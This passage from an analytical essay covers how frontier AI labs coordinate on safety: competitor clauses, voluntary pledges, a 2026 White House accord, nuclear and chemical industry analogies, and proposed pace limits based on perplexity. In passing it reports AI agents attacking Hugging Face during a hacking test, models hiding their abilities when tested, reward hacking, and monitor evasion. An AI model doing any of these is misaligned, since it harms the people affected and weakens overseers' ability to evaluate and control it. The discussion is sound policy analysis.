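OpenAI had addressed competitors' conduct in its own rules ten months earlier, in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a rival lacks comparable safeguards, but only for the ability in question and only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it is.

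These are real limits. OpenAI can't use a rumour about a competitor as an excuse, and two labs with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the other labs may all lower their standards to just above those of the least careful one. Each could truthfully say it was adding little to a danger someone else had created, even if together they were adding a lot.

Suppose each lab attached such a clause to its promise about authorised tasks. One lab that trained a similar model without showing that the model stayed within its task could then release every other lab from its promise. An engineer who objected to the next training run would have to point to the missing evidence and also argue about what a competitor had done, which she probably knows much less about.

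### What the two companies did in August

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI swapped their usual roles. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced it had paused some of its training (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not make the pause conditional on Anthropic doing the same.

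This fits poorly with a simple version of the race model, in which a lab would have treated its rival's confidence as a reason to carry on. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach. The investigation alone probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, according to outside experts' estimates in Fortune (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left.

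If Freedman is right, competition was pushing OpenAI towards caution, because the labs also compete for staff, many of whom care about safety. He expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document the case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. A good test of OpenAI's restraint will be whether the finished rules still let it lower its requirements when a rival is careless.

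### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition for staff can improve the whole industry. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and adds that rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

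It is plausible that one company's safety commitments lead others to make similar ones, and there is some evidence for this. Within a few months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

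But in both cases the rivals had other reasons to act. Governments were already pressing labs for safety policies in 2023, and by November 2026 the Hugging Face attack and a White House accord that encouraged outside evaluation had given OpenAI reasons too. Amodei's account of the recruits is also from memory, and he is defending the strategy on which he founded his company.

Better evidence should be obtainable, because labs know which candidates turned them down and often why. If several labs shared this information with an independent researcher, she could check whether candidates' complaints about a missing practice increased before a lab adopted it. She could also look for practices that spread without an accident or new law to explain them.

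The practices would have to include burdensome ones. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so rivals may do it just to look responsible. A rule that delays training is a much harder test. Amodei would have a strong case if one lab adopted the promise about authorised tasks, lost several weeks by keeping it, and then saw rivals adopt it because candidates kept asking about it. So far, the record on burdensome promises is discouraging. For more than two years, Anthropic kept its pledge not to train without adequate safeguards, but it then gave up the pledge because it expected rivals not to show the same restraint.

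Even if good practices spread, Anthropic may have sped up the race by joining it. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field by being ahead. The race model gives a rough idea of how much good a newcomer would have to do to offset this. With μ and e at 1, adding a third team lowers everyone's safety from 0.5 to 0.33. To bring it back to 0.5, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all three teams by a third, or publish techniques that cut the resources everyone needs for precautions by a third. Enmity is hard to measure, but labs could report how much time and computing power their safeguards use, as OpenAI has done for its monitoring, and how much of both a rival's published work has saved them.

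## Pledges made by companies together

A good practice that spreads through job candidates reaches rival labs slowly, and only if candidates care about it. Labs can also make the same promise at the same time, which is attractive mainly because it can reassure each lab about the others. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab holds back once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, and a signed promise might convince it of that.

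A pledge gives rivals little reassurance if a careless lab would probably sign it too. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is careful, and that a careful rival would certainly sign. If a careless rival would sign 90% of the time, because signing has no consequences, a signature raises the lab's estimate only to 43% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9)), and the lab keeps racing. If inspectors would expose a careless rival, so that it would sign only 20% of the time, a signature raises the estimate to 77%, and the lab holds back.

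Even a pledge that is easy to make has other uses. Outsiders can hold every company to one text instead of comparing a dozen differently worded policies. Legislators can borrow from that text later, knowing that the companies have already agreed to its substance.

### From Washington to Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have testers attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with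 problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024.

The National Law Review reported that the government did not enforce the commitments and that, according to industry leaders, they matched what the seven companies were already doing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

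Companies promised more in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, which is close to the promise about authorised tasks.

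The Seoul commitments had a real effect. Only a few companies had a framework beforehand, and twelve of the twenty had published one by the end of 2025. But each company chose its own threshold and could change it. When Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge in February 2026, it arguably also retreated from its Seoul commitments, but no one was responsible for deciding whether it had.

Loose wording caused disputes even over simple promises. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model, and published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The disagreement was largely about whether an experimental release counts as a release, which clearer drafting would have settled.

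### How well companies kept their word

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to the public disclosures of all 16 signatories. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Overall, the seven original signatories averaged about 69%, and the companies that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

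These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret, to avoid helping thieves, would still score zero. The gap between early and late signatories is also hard to interpret. One possible explanation is that several of the later companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell software to businesses, so promises written for frontier labs fitted them badly. Another is that the first seven had helped to shape the text around what they already did, as the industry's own comments at the time suggest. Wang and colleagues seem right to conclude that companies that make public commitments should also publish how they are meeting them, in a form that others can check.

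Companies scored lower in a similar assessment of the Seoul commitments. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues judged the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

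The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the promises were any good. Low scores from Stelling and colleagues partly reflect a demanding standard, but one of the gaps they found in almost every framework is serious by any standard. Companies generally did not specify the level of ability at which they would pause development, even though the Seoul text included a very similar commitment.

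### Rivals look at each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a standing body for AI labs, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing, funds outside research and gives members a place to share what they have learned. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

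Sharing information through the Forum helps when every member gains from a warning, such as one about a new trick for getting round safeguards. The Forum cannot inspect a member or delay a release, so it helps much less when one member gains by cutting corners on safety.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models for misbehaviour, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the same tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to test whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered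 more often and were wrong more often.

A rival is a good examiner in some ways because it understands the technology, has tests that the other company has never trained against, and has no wish to flatter. Anthropic and OpenAI also cooperated during a dispute. Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, but kept access open for safety testing.

But all the models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. Neither company could examine the other's training runs or internal tests, which is where OpenAI's agents went wrong a year later. A company that dislikes its results can also decline to take part next time.

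### Seventeen days in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the labs' leaders were proposing rules for the whole industry. In July, Hassabis suggested a "Frontier AI Standards Body", funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Two weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Between the two proposals, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied companies behind open models, which anyone can download, arguing that they give defenders more tools.

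On 12 September Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace of development. Their agreement was striking, especially because Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024. Any lab that had privately wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone now knew that its main rivals also claimed to want a slowdown.

The leaders had agreed on a direction but not on what pacing would limit or who would check. The most definite promise was Amodei's on embedded evaluators, which Altman matched. A leader who intended to carry on at full speed could have endorsed a slower pace just as easily, so the statements should have done little to persuade a sceptical rival. They also led to an antitrust lawsuit.

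The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers the term. The idea for the accord apparently came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He pitched it at the dinner and later drafted it, according to reports that Stan (2026) collects in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

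The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and in Seoul. No Chinese lab took part.

The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

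1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. It looks for risks involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensures that its models do not break into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** These staff check that the controls and monitoring work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they find.
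3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, which is sensible because each layer exists to catch failures in the one before it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had monitors but was not running them on the tests in question. An internal team responsible for checking coverage might well have noticed. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring would have had another place to send their warning, and an auditor might have asked to see it. The New York Times reported on those emails on the day of the signing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

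The accord contains nothing about pace. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The change from 12 September is easier to understand given who had joined. An agreement that everyone must sign tends to go no further than the least willing signatory will accept. Zuckerberg and Huang were not among the four leaders who had endorsed slowing down, and a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

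Under the four layers, a lab could also break the promise about authorised tasks without breaking the accord. Its staff could find that a model strays from its task, report this to the auditor and the board, and start fixing it while training continued. The accord requires companies to fix the problems they find, but it does not require them to stop training in the meantime.

### What the signatories have done since

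Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). The administration now has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

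At a meeting with the task force in early December, the six companies accepted the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

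These dates are an improvement because anyone can now see whether a company has missed one, but they mostly cover setup. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has examined a model.

Some signatories have little left to do, though others probably have more. OpenAI already had a safety committee on its foundation's board, and the embedded evaluators it admitted in November may count as its outside assessors, since the text accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. The minimum standards due in January will be more informative than the appointments. A company could include the promise about authorised tasks in its standards, with a test and a pass mark, which would give the auditor something definite to check. It could also meet the deadline by writing only that it takes unintended access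 seriously.

### Can a text be morally binding?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsweek commentary replied that AI cannot conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms. The remark about AI is misplaced because the accord is meant to bind companies, not their models. The remark about boardrooms raises a fair worry but is too sweeping, given that OpenAI shelved a model that same month even though no law required it to.

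There is a reasonable case for a pledge of this kind. The companies signed it about a week after the idea came up, while Congress had passed no law on frontier models in three years. Nobody yet knows how to write a good test for whether an agent stays within its task, so a rule that companies can revise every few months has some advantages over a statute. The deadlines also show that companies can make a vague promise more definite when someone keeps asking about it. Amodei signed the pledge and called it "a start", though he wants much stronger rules.

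A moral promise can also gain some legal force indirectly. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and securities law forbids them to deceive investors. If a signatory falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, it could face a lawsuit over that claim, even though nobody could sue it for breaking the accord.

The main argument against the accord is that little would hold companies to their promise if keeping it became expensive. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and has no legal force. It also sets no penalty. Shame can serve as one only if outsiders learn of the breach, and under the four layers the bad news goes to the company's own board. Trump's officials are best placed to object, but his adviser David Sacks has already declared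 that the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. Having presented the accord as a success, the administration has little reason to announce that a signatory broke it.

The accord may also make a law less likely. It contains the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This is much weaker than the Biden administration's description of its own commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and even those produced no federal statute. Companies that want to avoid regulation can now point to the accord as evidence that regulation is unnecessary. But if a legislator did want to act, it would be hard to call the four layers unreasonable, because six companies have signed up to them.

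The choice of auditor may matter more than any of this. An auditor whom a company selects and pays has a reason to keep that company happy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, measured this effect in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

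Gujarat's plants faced legal limits and real penalties, so the experiment doesn't show that honest auditing is enough by itself. Measuring smoke is also far easier than measuring whether an agent can be trusted. Still, the remedy would cost little to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and the task force could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests.

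### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries tried to police themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, members reported their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

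King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members. They used public records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 American chemical facilities, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and checked whether each facility polluted more or less than others of its size and type. Companies that joined already tended to pollute more than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

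This result is strong evidence against the idea that signing a code will by itself raise standards. It doesn't prove that membership made any company worse, because companies chose whether to join, and those expecting trouble may have had the most use for a good reputation. But if a code is easy to sign and nobody checks compliance, it may attract the worst companies when they have the most to gain from looking reputable.

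*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) later estimated that membership in the programme cut accidents at chemical plants by about two-thirds, although the same two researchers found that it increased air pollution. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI pledges may be more effective at preventing the theft of model weights, which hurts the lab, than at slowing a training run whose risks fall on everyone else.

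The nuclear industry's programme was much stricter. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team of experienced people, some borrowed from other plants, to watch a plant at work for around two weeks. The team then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

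INPO doesn't publish its grades, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives at an annual meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the standard account, describes how uncomfortable this is for whoever comes last. The grades also affect how much a company pays the industry's shared insurer. A plant that ignores INPO may have to deal with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can shut the plant down.

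These pressures combined at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years and got little response. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's leadership, which reached the board, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had been accurate all along, but the company acted on it only after the closure stopped the plant from earning money.

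American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this, because every operator joined and there are no non-members for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and mergers account for part of the later gains. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed over years of visits.

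| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | Visiting experts, some from other plants | Company staff and an auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the results | The company and its trade association | Chief executives of all the operators | The company's own directors |
| Cost of a bad result | Very little | Higher insurance costs, embarrassment before peers, possible closure by the regulator | None laid down |
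| Who stays outside | Most chemical companies | No American operator | Microsoft, Amazon and foreign labs |

Full membership matters because an accident at one company can threaten the others, which is why Rees chose the title *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, each nuclear operator believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in America, so a badly run plant in another state threatened its own survival. Frontier labs may be starting to feel a similar fear. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face brought demands for regulation of the whole industry, including companies whose agents had not taken part.

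The comparison doesn't account for competition between AI labs. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated. An operator that shared its best safety methods lost no customers, and it could usually recover the cost of improvements through its prices. A frontier lab that shows a rival's engineers how it trains and controls a model may lose its lead. It is therefore hard to imagine Anthropic's staff spending two weeks inspecting OpenAI, even though they would be excellent at it.

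Some of INPO's methods could still work despite this difference. Independent evaluators could give all six signatories the same tests, grade only their safety controls, and read the grades aloud to the six chief executives in one room. This would reveal little about how advanced each lab's next model was. An insurer could put pressure on labs with poor grades by charging them more, provided that they had to buy enough cover for the extra expense to matter. The power to close a plant is harder to replace, because no private body can close a frontier lab.

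## Setting and checking a limit on the pace of AI

The White House accord puts no limit on how fast its signatories may develop AI. Companies that wanted a limit would have to agree on what to measure, what value is too high, who checks, and what a lab must do when it reaches that value. As of late 2026, the labs have argued mostly about what to measure. A bad measure would let a lab obey the limit without slowing down.

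### Computing power

The traditional measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A lab can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models they cover. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would take about four months to reach that total.

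Leading models often fall below a threshold of 10^26 training operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published in December, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer. Better algorithms have improved the models more than bigger training runs have. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of today's models, but further progress in algorithms would presumably make it obsolete too.

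A limit on all of a lab's research computing power would be harder to get round, since labs still need huge amounts for experiments and reinforcement learning. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities. They want a definition of capabilities work that remains effective when companies relabel projects and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work.

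This would have covered OpenAI's shift of computing power in August from the restricted Astra models to others. But somebody has to classify each job, and some jobs belong in both categories. For example, training a model to stay within its authorised task makes it both safer and a better product.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A limit could instead depend on what a model can do. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has four steps:

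1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails an agreed set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

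Under a company's own safety framework, a lab that finds a danger stops while its rivals carry on. In a coordinated pause they all stop, so a lab loses less by looking for dangers. Alaga and Schuett describe a loose version, in which only public pressure makes developers pause, and three firmer ones. Developers could sign an agreement, share an auditor whose findings trigger a pause for all of them, or be required by law to pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists such a pause among the ways labs could work together and notes that the details of a formal agreement still need work.

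In August 2026 the labs completed about half of this procedure. OpenAI announced that it was worried about Astra and paused some of its work, but no agreement required Anthropic to pause its own related work.

The scheme depends on the quality of its tests. A lab that tests carelessly will find no dangerous abilities and so won't stop development, which is a good reason for labs to share an auditor. Models that detect they are being tested may also hide their abilities. A failed test comes late, because the model already has the dangerous ability by then. Testing can also cause harm itself, as when the attack on Hugging Face started during a test of hacking ability.

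### The speed of AI research

A limit could apply directly to recursive self-improvement, one of the two concerns that led Amodei to call for pacing. For example, a rule might bar a lab from using AI to more than double the pace of its research. Applying it would require knowing how fast the lab would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Labs publish substitute measures, such as OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, but a day of an agent's work has no fixed value. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

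Amodei has suggested a simpler rule, a cooling-off period. After a lab finishes training a new frontier model, it would wait some days before using the model for research on AI capabilities, and evaluators would examine the model in the meantime. To check this, an inspector would need only the dates when training finished and when the lab began using the model for that research. The effect would depend on how often new models arrive. If a lab finished a stronger model every six weeks, a one-week wait would leave it using the older model for one week in every six.

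### Perplexity

OpenAI prefers a measure called perplexity. A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the tokens that actually come next. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

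perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, and their average is 1.040. The exponential of 1.040 is about 2.83, whereas a perfect predictor would score 1. The model was therefore as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time.

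Researchers call the average itself, 1.040 here, the loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Lower values are better, and a lab therefore crosses the limit by going below it.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. This is plausible, since predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program often requires following its logic. Perplexity reduces a model's general ability to one number, it doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might therefore give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

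Pachocki published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5. On a sample of the company's code, the loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. He acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In the race model described earlier, telling competitors this is usually the wrong kind of openness. A lab could instead give its losses to an evaluator, who would announce only whether the lab was within the limit.

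In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger whose posts on the staff letter appeared under the name thezvi, welcomed the figures but objected that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

His other objection is that labs divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1 in 64. A second model that gave it the same probability but divided it into two tokens instead of four would have a perplexity of 8, although it predicted the text equally well. Labs can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to use the same text. That text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly good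 score.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman turned Pachocki's idea into a proposal for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

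They suggest perplexity as the shared measure and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where this threshold should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that loosens only when a lab produces good evidence still restrains the lab until then. But Downes would be right in practice if each lab judged its own evidence.

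The level of the first limit will indicate how serious OpenAI is. A limit at a loss of 0.75 would permit GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI's unreleased model has already passed it. OpenAI would have to stop developing that model or show that people can still monitor it, and Pachocki himself has said that reading models' reasoning is becoming less reliable. A limit at 0.70 would not yet require OpenAI to do anything.

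### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki's article, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's losses in return. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but they aren't comparable because the two companies measure loss on different text.

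Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. His main reason is that it misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures for four older OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
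|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI down, using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by about 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%.

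If the same were true at frontier labs, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because none of the developers in the sample was working under a cap, and a lab that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov gives a similar caveat.

Kaplan also argues that labs could easily game a limit on loss. A lab could change how it ends pretraining, or add other training goals, so that its model predicts text slightly worse but is just as capable after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, however capable it is. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a lab would give up almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability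 index, however, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

This is a serious problem if labs report their own numbers. But researchers use loss to predict how good a model will be, so a lab that distorted its official figure would probably keep an accurate one for its own use, and an inspector inside the lab could ask for it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap might make AI less safe, because labs would do much more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores or cheat. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2.

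Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is fairly weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

Kaplan would track several measures together instead of one number: loss as an early warning, capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder for a lab to game, but the measures will sometimes disagree, which would make it easier for the lab to argue that it had not crossed the line. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that progress in monitoring and AI's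 share of the work of building new models deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

Kaplan's preference for capability scores does not look self-serving. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and Anthropic's November model scores 186.3, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so on these figures a limit on the index would stop Anthropic before OpenAI. However, Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable conditions.

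### Amodei's three steps

Whatever the labs decide to measure, rivals need a reason to believe the result. In September Amodei proposed a plan that begins with inspection:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab admits them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
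3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The steps need not happen strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own because that step didn't require anyone else's agreement. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, which would have left researchers little to study. Current models provide plenty of material, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

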